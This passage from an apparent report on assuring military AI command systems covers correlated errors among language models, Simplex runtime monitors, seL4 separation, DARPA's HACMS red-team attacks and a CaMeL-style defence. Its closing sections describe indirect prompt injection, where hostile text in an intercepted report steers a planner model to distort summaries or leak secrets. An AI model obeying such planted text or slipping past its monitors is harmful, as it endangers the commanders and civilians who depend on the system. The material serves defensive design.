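According to Ron and colleagues, the software researcher Hatton later repeated part of the 1986 experiment with a different program. He also found that versions did not fail independently, but argued that having several could still be worthwhile. Knight and Leveson's figures support him up to a point. Their average program failed 700 times per million tests, while the average group of three failed about 40 times. That 17-fold improvement is large, although independent failures would have reduced the number to about 1.5.

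The case against building several versions is that they cost several times as much to write, test and maintain, and a buyer could instead spend the whole budget on improving one. Groups of three compare well with the average program, but they do not always beat the best one. In the 2026 experiment, none of the 11 admitted programs written with OpenAI's Codex agent had any failures, so a buyer who had used only Codex would have done better than one who mixed agents for diversity.

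That buyer would have needed luck, though, because the acceptance test could not identify the good programs. A program that fails on 419 cases in a million passes 200 random tests about 92 per cent of the time. Ruling out that failure rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 7,200 error-free cases, and someone must know the right answer to each. If a buyer cannot check that many cases, using three versions is a reasonable way to protect against having picked a bad one.

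Coding agents make extra versions cheap to write, but each one still needs testing and updating. A buyer might offset the cost of the extra versions by testing each one less, a saving that Avizienis had suggested combining versions might allow. This is dangerous if the versions share a mistake, because less testing makes it more likely that the mistake reaches the system in service.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

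Much of the work in a command system, such as labelling a vessel or summarising a report, calls for judgement and is less clear-cut than whether a program meets its specification. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred language models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Some of the excess probably arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which the random baseline does not account for.

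Models from the same company shared errors more often. Accurate models also shared more errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A command that picks the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

Models from different suppliers can also be closely alike. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A buyer would have discovered the resemblance only by comparing their mistakes.

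### The co-failure ceiling

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all the models in a large group are wrong at once. Chen calls this co-failure rate β. It is a share of all cases, whereas the β of the beta-factor model is a share of one component's failures. Chen's β corresponds roughly to that model's shared-failure term, βp.

A voter, or a program that sends each question to the most suitable model, can only return an answer that some member of the group gave, so it is wrong whenever every member is wrong. The accuracy of any such arrangement therefore cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate.

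Engineers more often report the correlation between two models' errors, but Chen shows that this pairwise correlation does not determine β. The table gives an invented example in which two groups of three components answer 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Number of questions out of 100 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Each component is wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Any given pair is wrong together | 2 | 2 |
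| All three are wrong | 2 | 0 |
| A majority is wrong | 2 | 6 |

All three pairs in group A share the same two errors, while each pair in group B shares a different two. Every measurement of one or two components gives the same result for both groups, but the co-failure rate is 2 per cent in A and zero in B. A majority vote still does worse in B, because each pair can outvote the correct component on a different two cases. The ceiling is what a perfect selector could reach, and a vote may fall well short of it.

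Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4, on 330 open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3.0 to 8.1 per cent). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3 per cent. This is below the whole confidence interval, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the observed figure is based on so few problems. The gap grew with the number of models, which suggests that pairwise correlations understate shared failure most in large groups.

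The form of the question strongly affected how often all the models failed together. Chen gave them the same 79 science questions with and without multiple-choice options. All the models failed on the same 10 questions without the options, but on none with them. Part of the reason is that a large group guessing among a few options will usually include one that guesses right. Having the coastal command's planners choose from a short list of actions would probably lower their co-failure rate in the same way, but the commander would not know which planner had guessed right.

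### When a vote does worse than its best member

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 per cent correctly. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, lower than each of the four best models alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one was right.

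Manrique and colleagues blame shared errors, because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Unequal quality must also have contributed, since the weakest model scored only 57.7 per cent and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The vote did improve on picking a model at random, as the average model scored about 75 per cent. Voting among the missile-interceptor programs likewise protected against choosing a poor program but could not match the best one.

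Adding more models would not have helped with some of the hardest questions, because they depended on a document that no model had been given or on a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data.

Chen found a similar penalty for mixing strong and weak models. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member on a harder set of questions and 2 points below on an easier mixture. A designer who adds a weak model for diversity can make the system worse. Giving better models more weight should reduce the penalty, but the designer has to know which models are better on the cases that matter.

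### Choosing models that differ

Combining different models works better when they are about equally good. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model. The mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average, and it scored higher in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics problems, its 2-point advantage was not statistically significant.

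In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to choose such groups without a graded test. Their measure compares how models put their answers together rather than what the answers mean. It uses file compression, which shortens a text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two models' responses compress much better together than separately, the responses share patterns. They then shuffle the characters and repeat the calculation so they can remove the part of the result that comes only from response length and character frequency.

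They applied the measure to 38 models' responses to 100 ordinary chat prompts. The models included GPT-5.6, GPT-4o-mini, Granite 4.1 and a version of Grok. They then selected the 200 most diverse groups from more than 500,000 possible groups of five and tested them on ten unrelated sets of questions. Under majority voting, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of equally capable models, and slightly more correct answers, 72.4 against 71.6.

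Removing one wrong answer in ten is a modest gain, but it requires no extra models, and the models can be selected without using questions whose answers are known. Selecting models whose answers differed in meaning removed fewer errors. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups declined to answer more often than the other groups and were right about as often when they did answer. In a command system, this would replace some wrongful actions with failures to act.

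Another experiment gives a reason not to choose models for diversity alone. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim. They used 15 models with downloadable weights and read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

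Their formula explains why. If the two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose both models accept 20 per cent of false claims and ρ is 0.36. They then both err on 9.8 per cent of false claims. Replacing one with a model from another family might lower ρ to 0.26, but if the replacement accepts 25 per cent of false claims, the shared errors fall only to 9.5 per cent. A buyer should compare how often whole groups of models fail on realistic cases, because this rate reflects both accuracy and correlation.

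### Several object detectors on one vehicle

The coastal command's fusion component has to find and label objects, so evidence from computer vision is closer to its task than evidence from legal questions. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested groups of detectors on images from a driving simulator. The standard score for object detection, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that are not there.

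The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588. A group of four (RetinaNet, YOLOv8n, RT-DETR and FCOS) scored 0.609 when the system kept every object that at least half of them reported. Adding a fifth detector, SSD, lowered the score to 0.559. SSD was the weakest of the five, but adding it also raised the number of detectors that had to report an object from two to three, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

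Nagao and Machida also measured the share of detections that at least one detector in a group got right, the equivalent of Chen's ceiling for vision models. It rose from 81 per cent with YOLOv8n alone to 96 per cent with all five detectors, but the simple vote achieved little of this potential improvement. Groups that mixed architectures had more room for improvement than groups made up mainly of YOLO detectors, which tended to make the same mistakes.

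They then used a single detector, YOLOv8n, with up to five cameras mounted side by side. The share of detections that at least one view got right rose to 90 per cent, but the voted score fell from 0.522 with one camera to 0.374 with five. The fall was partly due to the scoring, which put the outer cameras at a disadvantage by counting only what was visible from the centre camera. All five cameras also captured the same scene in the same light, from positions at most 1.2 metres apart.

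### What can make components differ

Using different kinds of sensor is a more promising way to get diversity than adding cameras. Fog hides a boat from a camera but affects radar much less, so the vessels that are hard to label from radar alone should differ from those that are hard to label from camera images. This difference disappears if every component receives the same merged picture, so the coastal command would have to let at least one component label vessels from the radar data alone, before fusion.

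Training data could also affect how often components fail together, but none of these experiments varied it alone. Suppliers rarely disclose enough for a buyer to judge how far two models' data overlap. An armed force can collect its own data, such as images of local fishing boats in fog. Training all three components on these images may well be better than keeping them for one so that the three differ, because according to Gorbett and colleagues' formula, greater accuracy also reduces shared errors.

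Designers can also give components different tasks. Rewording the same request barely helped in Pato Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, so the task itself has to change. One component might label a vessel from its image, while another uses the vessel's past movements to predict where it would go next if it were a fishing boat. A vessel that looks like a missile craft but moves like a fishing boat would then deserve a closer look.

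Gorbett and colleagues use a related check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They present a claim and its opposite separately, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The coastal command could ask each component whether a vessel is military and, separately, whether it is civilian, and two yeses would reveal an error. But a component that consistently mistakes fishing boats for missile craft would still pass.

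The greatest differences may come from pairing AI with a method that doesn't use it. Almeida and colleagues paired programs written by AI models with programs that people had written before such models were common. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed on the same case. In most comparisons across three programming problems, mixed pairs improved reliability more than pairs from a single source. In one example, pairing reduced failures about 407-fold for mixed pairs, 212-fold for two human programs and 119-fold for two AI programs. The exact factors are unreliable because very few failures remain among such good programs. On one problem, some mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for.

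For the coastal command, a non-AI method could be a fixed rule that no vessel counts as a missile craft until radar has recorded it moving faster than a fishing boat can. Neither fog nor gaps in training data would affect this rule. It would still have its own hard cases, especially a missile craft that approaches slowly among the fishing boats.

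## Can a simple, verified component stand behind an AI one?

The speed rule for missile craft is simple enough for engineers to check completely, but the AI component beside it is not. Runtime assurance uses this difference by having a monitor track an unproven component and switch control to a simple, verified one when the system nears a safety limit. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered so that engineers could test complex new controllers without endangering the critical systems they run on.

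### How the Simplex architecture works

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts. The advanced controller, which can be an AI model, does the job well but comes with no guarantee. The safe controller is simpler and usually more cautious, and engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. The monitor determines which of the two controls the machine. The following cycle repeats many times a second:

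1. Sensors measure the current state, such as position and speed.
2. The advanced controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to by the next check.
4. If the safe controller could still recover from that state, the machine carries out the action. If not, the safe controller takes over.
5. The advanced controller gets control back only after the system has had time to settle.

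Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues explain in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) that rapid switching between controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, and that the waiting time prevents such switching.

The monitor does not need information about how the advanced controller works, so an armed force could replace the AI model without verifying the monitor again, as long as the vehicle, its sensors and its safety limits stay the same.

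The switch must come while the safe controller can still recover. Suppose an AI model drives an uncrewed supply truck at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the safe controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks the road every half second, the truck may travel for that long before the brakes come on. With speed v, delay t and braking rate a, it needs a distance of

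vt + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

If the monitor switches only 30 metres before an obstacle, the truck hits it at about 14 metres per second, even though the monitor and the brakes both work. The monitor must also allow for what the AI model could do in the half second before the next check. If the model could speed the truck up by 1 metre per second in that time, the truck would need about 54 metres to stop.

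### Experiments with learned controllers

Jäger and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path, because it would drive on a pavement about 2 metres wide. The advanced controller was a neural network whose training they had cut short so that it would drive badly. The safe controller was a standard steering method limited to half a metre per second. They ran the safe controller about 1.2 million times from different starting positions to find where it could recover. In the region they judged recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.68 metres from the path. They set the switch to the safe controller at 0.63 metres, because the robot could move 5 centimetres between checks.

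On a track with sharp corners, the network strayed up to 2.75 metres on its own but 0.94 metres under Simplex. Its average speed fell from 0.81 to 0.50 metres per second under Simplex. A fully trained network also exceeded the limit on its own, reaching 1.38 metres, but stayed within it under Simplex, reaching 0.71 metres.

The robot stayed within its limit, but the badly trained network took it well past the 0.68 metres that the analysis predicted. The sharp corners created situations that the 1.2 million simulations had not covered. A safe controller verified by simulation can have gaps in its testing, much as an AI model can have gaps in its training data.

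Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a real rover that a neural network drove along a corridor. The monitor used distances from a laser scanner rather than camera images, which are harder to interpret reliably. As the rover neared an obstacle, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe controller stopped it within 100 milliseconds.

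They also imitated an intruder who doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still reached the end of the course because the safe controller limited its speed near the walls. The intruder could not reach the monitor or the safe controller, which ran in an isolated part of the computer with no internet access. The attack was mild, since it changed only one number, but it shows that Simplex can limit the damage from a compromised AI component as well as a faulty one.

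The main drawback of such a safety layer is needless intervention. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), an AI driver in a simulator failed to notice a stationary obstacle. With the obstacle in its own lane, the AI driver crashed in all 10 runs on its own and in none with a safety layer. With the obstacle in the next lane, the AI driver completed every run on its own. An older version of the safety layer often braked to a halt, so only 10 per cent of runs reached the end. That rose to 70 per cent when the safety layer could use the AI driver's lane markings to determine that the obstacle was not in the way.

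Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on AI output that nobody can verify. Bansal and colleagues prove that their exception to this rule preserves the safety guarantee because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, the obstacles are stationary and the vehicle is moving slowly enough to stop in time. They also prove that the safety layer must not use any AI output that the component it checks depends on, because one error could then affect both.

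### Aircraft and spacecraft

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the advanced controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares an F-16's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out in a tight turn, the system pulls it up at the last instant. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Flying into the ground accounts for three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes.

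The military has since extended Auto GCAS to other aircraft. It entered service on the F-35 in 2019 and will eventually protect more than 3,200 of them, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). According to AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, in November 2025 the US Navy and Marine Corps passed major milestones towards installing such systems in their F/A-18s and admitted that the technology could have prevented several fatal crashes.

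Air Combat Command lists as one design requirement that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Waiting until the last instant lets pilots fly low and manoeuvre hard without interruption. The system can wait that long only because it can accurately calculate when that instant comes.

Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent, because the other aircraft is moving and its pilot may turn. The laboratory had developed and flight-tested a combined system for both dangers by 2017. Several years later it still lacked a suitable encrypted data link for aircraft to share their positions, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*.

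The Space Shuttle had four primary computers that ran the same flight program and a backup that ran a simpler program written by a different contractor. The crew could switch to the backup by hand if a software fault disabled the other four. On 10 April 1981, NASA called off the first launch because the backup could not synchronise with the primary computers. A timing error during start-up had put the primary computers slightly out of step with the data that the backup was set to receive. The fault was in the coordination between the two systems, which was needed only because the Shuttle had a backup. The Shuttle flew two days later, and no crew ever had to switch to the backup in flight.

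### When the probabilities can be multiplied

Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two AI components to find how often both fail, because cases that are hard for one are often hard for the other. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that multiplication is valid in a special case. Channel A is complex and fails on a share p_A of demands, which are occasions when the system must act. Channel B is so simple that it may contain no faults, and p_B is the probability that it contains at least one. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state.

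If B is free of faults, the system never fails on a demand. If B has a fault, they make the pessimistic assumption that it fails whenever A does. The system can then fail only if A fails and B has a fault:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

The two probabilities can be multiplied because p_B is the probability that B contains a fault, which does not vary from one demand to the next. Fog may make A more likely to fail on a particular vessel, but it does not change whether B contains a fault. If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B contains a fault, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000 (10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵).

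The result rests on several assumptions:

- The channels share almost no equipment, and either can make the system safe on its own.
- Being free of faults means that B never fails dangerously. Its specification must therefore be right, as well as its code.
- Testers have measured p_A on cases that match real use. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible down to about 1 in 10,000.
- The calculation leaves out random hardware failures, which engineers must add separately.
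- Any doubt that affects both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, goes into a separate allowance, C.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which matches a limit in British nuclear guidance on claims about common-cause failures. This raises the bound in the example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 50,000. Improving the channels cannot bring the bound below C, much as adding components could not remove the shared-failure term in the beta-factor model.

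A military opponent undermines the third assumption. If the opponent can find inputs that always fool the AI component, p_A is effectively 1 for those inputs, and the bound rises to p_B, or 1 in 100 in this example. Protection then depends entirely on B, so B must not rely on the sensor or data that the opponent has manipulated.

Designers sometimes restrict a backup that can act on its own, because it can also act when it should not. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had a backup restricted in this way. Two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one in charge could not transmit its commands. A separate monitor measured the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored the monitor's low-fuel alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood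 and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since the control computers had better data. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended that the monitor should always be able to trigger the warning.

### What regulators accept

Nuclear regulators accepted simple backups for complex systems long before current AI models. The primary protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail at most once per 1,000 demands. A much simpler hardwired system can also shut down the reactor without software.

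Regulators now appear to be taking a similar approach to AI, according to a summary in *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026). In its 2024 assessment, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, and in its proposed 2026 rule for microreactors it anticipates autonomous operation. In civil aviation, guidance from European and US regulators places a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, with fixed limits and human supervision. The US Federal Aviation Administration introduced an AI-supported airspace management system in September 2026, but air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

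Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that these documents differ in status, ranging from a proposed rule to concept papers and roadmaps, and do not form a single certification regime. They work for MSBAI, whose product follows the same pattern, so they have an interest in presenting that pattern as a requirement. For military systems, they cite a June 2026 presidential memorandum that requires AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable under rigorous testing. Those are goals for the AI itself, so an armed force could try to meet them without installing a conventional backup.

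### Which command decisions can a rule check?

A computer can calculate when an aircraft must pull up to avoid the ground, because the terrain is mapped and does not move, but no similar calculation shows that a target is the wrong one. Fixed rules can still check parts of a proposed strike if the information they use is correct.

| Question about a proposed strike | Can a fixed rule answer it? | What the answer depends on |
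|---|---|---|
| Is the location on the no-strike list? | Yes | A complete and current list |
| Is it inside the permitted area? | Yes | Correct coordinates |
| Does the battery have enough missiles? | Yes | An accurate stock count |
| Is the order genuine? | Yes | Keys that no intruder has stolen |
| Is the vessel really a missile craft? | Only in part, for example from its speed | Sensor data and judgement |
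| Would the harm to civilians be excessive for the military gain? | No | A forecast and a moral and legal judgement |

The first check is only as reliable as its data. A rule that compared targets with the outdated US maps would have allowed the Minab school strike.

The last question is the test of proportionality in the law of war. A rule can enforce a limit, such as a maximum number of estimated civilian deaths, but a person has to choose the limit and someone or something has to make the estimate. If an AI component makes the estimate, the rule is no more reliable than that component.

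The same weakness affects any rule that uses an AI component's labels. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend independent checks on AI output wherever engineers can specify what a correct answer is. They warn that perception errors carry over into the descriptions of the world that such checks use. In the coastal command, a rule might let the battery fire only at vessels that the fusion component has labelled as missile craft. A fishing boat mislabelled as a missile craft would pass this check, because the planner and the rule both depend on that label. Bansal and colleagues' proof rules out this arrangement. A rule based on raw radar speed would avoid the problem.

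Zheng and colleagues also want AI components to report "unknown" when the evidence is poor. The order gateway could then refuse to forward an order to fire at a vessel labelled "unknown". This helps in doubtful cases but not when a component assigns a wrong label with high confidence.

### Monitoring the whole mission

Some faults ruin the mission but leave the vehicle safe. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty instructions that made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or use too much fuel. They ran 108 trials with each type of monitor. An ordinary Simplex monitor, which checked only for dangers such as collisions, detected none of these faults, and the car completed its mission in 44 per cent of trials, the same as with no monitor. A mission-level monitor predicted several steps ahead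 whether the car could still meet all its requirements. It raised the success rate to 73 per cent and cut the share of trials in which the car entered a forbidden area from 31 to 15 per cent.

Success again depended on early detection. A monitor that checked only whether the mission was currently on track detected faults in 41 per cent of trials, but the success rate stayed at 44 per cent because the warnings often came too late. Looking further ahead caused false alarms, and with a four-step forecast the mission-level monitor rejected 8 per cent of workable commands in trials without faults. In every trial that still failed, the fallback had taken over but could not rescue the mission because it could only slow down and stay in lane.

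A command system could use this kind of monitor to check fuel, forbidden areas and the order of tasks, because planners can write those requirements down. The monitor would not detect that the mission itself was a mistake.

The coastal command has no fallback that is always safe, but a monitor can at least make sure the commander gets the question in time. Suppose an unidentified boat approaches at 15 metres per second and must not come within 5 kilometres of the harbour. If the commander needs three minutes to decide and the battery needs one minute to fire and hit, the boat will cover 3.6 kilometres in those four minutes. The monitor must alert the commander while the boat is still at least 8.6 kilometres away. It can calculate this deadline from radar data alone, whatever label the fusion component has given the boat.

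## How does separation stop a fault or an intruder from spreading between subsystems?

Separation is meant to stop a failure in the coastal command's fusion component from crashing its monitor too, and to stop an intruder in either component from rewriting the other. Without that protection, the monitor might not be able to alert the commander in time. The National Academies committee describes limiting an opponent's access in this way as the first line of defence for military AI components.

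### Separate machines and partitions

The simplest form of separation is physical. Two computers in different rooms with different power supplies will not both stop because of one fire or one blown fuse. If no cable or radio link joins them, an intruder in one has no direct route to the other. But Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) note in *The HACMS program* that people periodically connect many supposedly isolated systems to others, often with a USB stick, to update their software.

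Separate machines take up money, weight and space, so aircraft designers often run several programs on one computer and give each its own partition. A partition is a share of the computer's memory, processing time and devices that other software on it cannot reach. The avionics standard ARINC 653 sets out how an operating system should provide partitions. It requires two kinds of separation:

- Spatial separation gives each partition its own region of memory. The hardware checks every access and blocks a program that tries to read or write elsewhere.
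- Temporal separation gives each partition fixed periods of processor time in a repeating schedule.

Suppose a computer in the coastal command repeats a 100-millisecond schedule that gives 60 milliseconds to the display software, 20 to the monitor and 20 to communications. If the display software gets stuck in an endless loop, the operating system interrupts it after 60 milliseconds, and the monitor still runs ten times a second. However, this schedule wastes processor time, because the display software cannot use the monitor's 20 milliseconds even when the monitor is idle.

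*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes a more flexible method that limits how much processor time each program can use. A network driver might get at most 2 microseconds in every 10, or 20 per cent of the processor, so a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds in every 100 will still finish on time however many messages arrive.

All the partitions on a computer stop if its power supply burns out. Redundant components should therefore run on separate machines, while partitions suit programs that do different jobs.

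### What the proofs about seL4 cover

Partitions are only as reliable as the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the hardware. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. By a rule of thumb that Heiser cites, programmers leave one to three bugs in every thousand lines, so these systems contain thousands of bugs.

The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Engineers can configure it as a separation kernel, which keeps partitions apart and allows only approved communication between them. Each program holds "capabilities", which are tokens that let it use a particular object in a particular way, such as reading one block of memory. A program without a capability for a channel cannot send anything through it.

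The kernel's developers proved, with software that checks each step, that the code does what its specification requires. Further proofs show that the kernel can stop one program from altering or reading another's data without permission. The first proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so splitting a program into ten equal, separate parts could ideally cut the total to a tenth (10 × (1/10)² = 1/10). The real reduction is smaller because the ten specifications together are longer than the original, but separation still makes a large system easier to verify, as well as harder to attack.

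The proofs rest on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists:

- The hardware works as the mathematical model predicts.
- About 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- The proof that secrets stay secret ignores timing channels, through which one program learns something from how long another takes.

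Heiser adds that the verification so far applies only to a kernel running on a single processor core. In July 2026, the main proof for the version that enforces time limits was complete for one type of processor and still under way for another.

One of these assumptions, that cache maintenance was correct, turned out to be false in 2026. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), the error meant that a program with unusually broad rights over memory could crash the whole system on some older Arm processors, even in verified configurations. Developers then audited the code outside the proofs and fixed more problems in version 17. The Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting a number of them. A buyer therefore needs to know which processor, configuration and version a supplier uses, since not all of them are verified.

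Timing channels are harder to close because some come from the processor itself. Sison (2026) recounts earlier tests on processors that had no instruction for clearing some of their internal state between programs, so software could not close every channel. The coastal command should therefore keep its order gateway's secret keys on a machine that runs nothing else.

### The HACMS tests

The best evidence that separation can contain a capable attacker comes from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team of professional attackers, who had the design documents and source code, tested the aircraft at the start and after each of three 18-month phases.

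At the start, the red team took over the quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, who helped rebuild both aircraft, report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (2018) that the team broke into the helicopter within an hour.

| Phase | Main changes to the software | Starting point of the attack | Result |
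|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New flight and communication software for the quadcopter | Radio link | No break-in after six weeks |
| 2 | seL4 on the mission computers, with the camera software in its own partition | Radio link, then full administrator rights in the camera partition | Camera software destroyed, but no escape from the partition and no effect on flight |
| 3 | More of the helicopter's flight software, and a verified limit on where it could fly | An infected maintenance device and infected camera software | The helicopter stayed inside its permitted area |

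According to DARPA's *HACMS*, programmers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of software. They used a language that rules out common memory errors and proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked proper credentials. DARPA later repeated the attack on the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board. The red team again failed to leave the camera partition, and the pilots noticed no change in handling.

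The builders could keep the commercial operating system on the helicopter's flight computer, which nobody had formally verified, because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, compares this approach to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. An armed force could use the same approach to add an AI component to an existing command system without rewriting the rest.

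The tests left out several ways of defeating an aircraft. The red team could not tamper with the hardware, and Cofer and colleagues accepted that no software can stop an opponent from jamming the radio. They also assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, so an attacker who stole a user's identity would defeat the design. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that the programme did not consider commands that look harmless but cause a failure.

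HACMS is encouraging for AI because an attacker with administrator rights is about the worst thing a partition can contain, and an AI component is unlikely to be worse. But the aircraft could fly without its camera software, so the barrier could block almost everything. The coastal command's planner needs the fusion component's labels, so the barrier between them has to let labels through, including wrong ones.

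### One-way links and guards

Armed forces keep secret and unclassified information on separate networks, but some data has to cross between them. A data diode is a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A common design has a light source on the sending side, a light detector on the receiving side and nothing that could carry a signal back. An unclassified weather service can then send data to a secret network, and no secrets can leak out through the same link.

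The receiver cannot confirm through the diode that a message arrived, so the sender must repeat messages or add error-correcting data. The diode also does not block harmful content moving in the permitted direction. Designers therefore choose the direction according to the danger. A one-way link into a secret network keeps secrets from leaving through it, while a link out of a control system lets outsiders see its readings but not change its settings.

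One-way links are harder to build between programs on the same computer, because information may leak back to the sender through how quickly the receiver accepts a message. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) describes work on seL4 mechanisms that would also close this backward channel.

A guard sits between two networks and checks each message against fixed rules before letting it through. For example, it might release a vessel's position and speed to an ally but remove the name of the sensor that found the vessel. Guards work well when every message has the same fields, because a rule can check, for instance, that a speed is a number between 0 and 60 knots. Free text is much harder to check, because a paragraph can reveal a secret or contain an instruction in many different wordings.

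Barriers also delay security updates, and stricter ones can keep out information that people need, as happened before the Minab strike.

### Why language models strain separation

Conventional software separates data from commands, so a number in a speed field stays a number unless a bug lets an attacker turn it into a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the commander's request and the text of an intercepted report in one stream, and training only makes it more likely to follow the request and treat the report as information. Hostile text in the report can therefore steer the model, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

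Partitions do not solve this problem, because the planner is supposed to read the report. Developers can train models to resist such text or filter it out beforehand. But according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), these methods depend on learned behaviour and give no firm guarantee. The danger grows with the model's permissions. A model that can only write a summary may produce a misleading one, while one that can also send messages may send secrets to the opponent.

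Agents also make it harder to know where the barriers should be. Richard and colleagues point out that agents may choose their own sources and tools while running, and that operators may add more agents after certification. The fielded system may then have different connections from the ones an evaluator approved.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, puts a barrier inside the agent. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how they work together:

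1. A privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to use and in what order.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a name or a summary. It has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, fixed rules check these labels and allow or refuse the action.

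Suppose the commander asks the planner to summarise the day's intercepted messages and send the summary to the duty officer. Hidden instructions in one message might distort the summary, but they could not add a second recipient, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the message.

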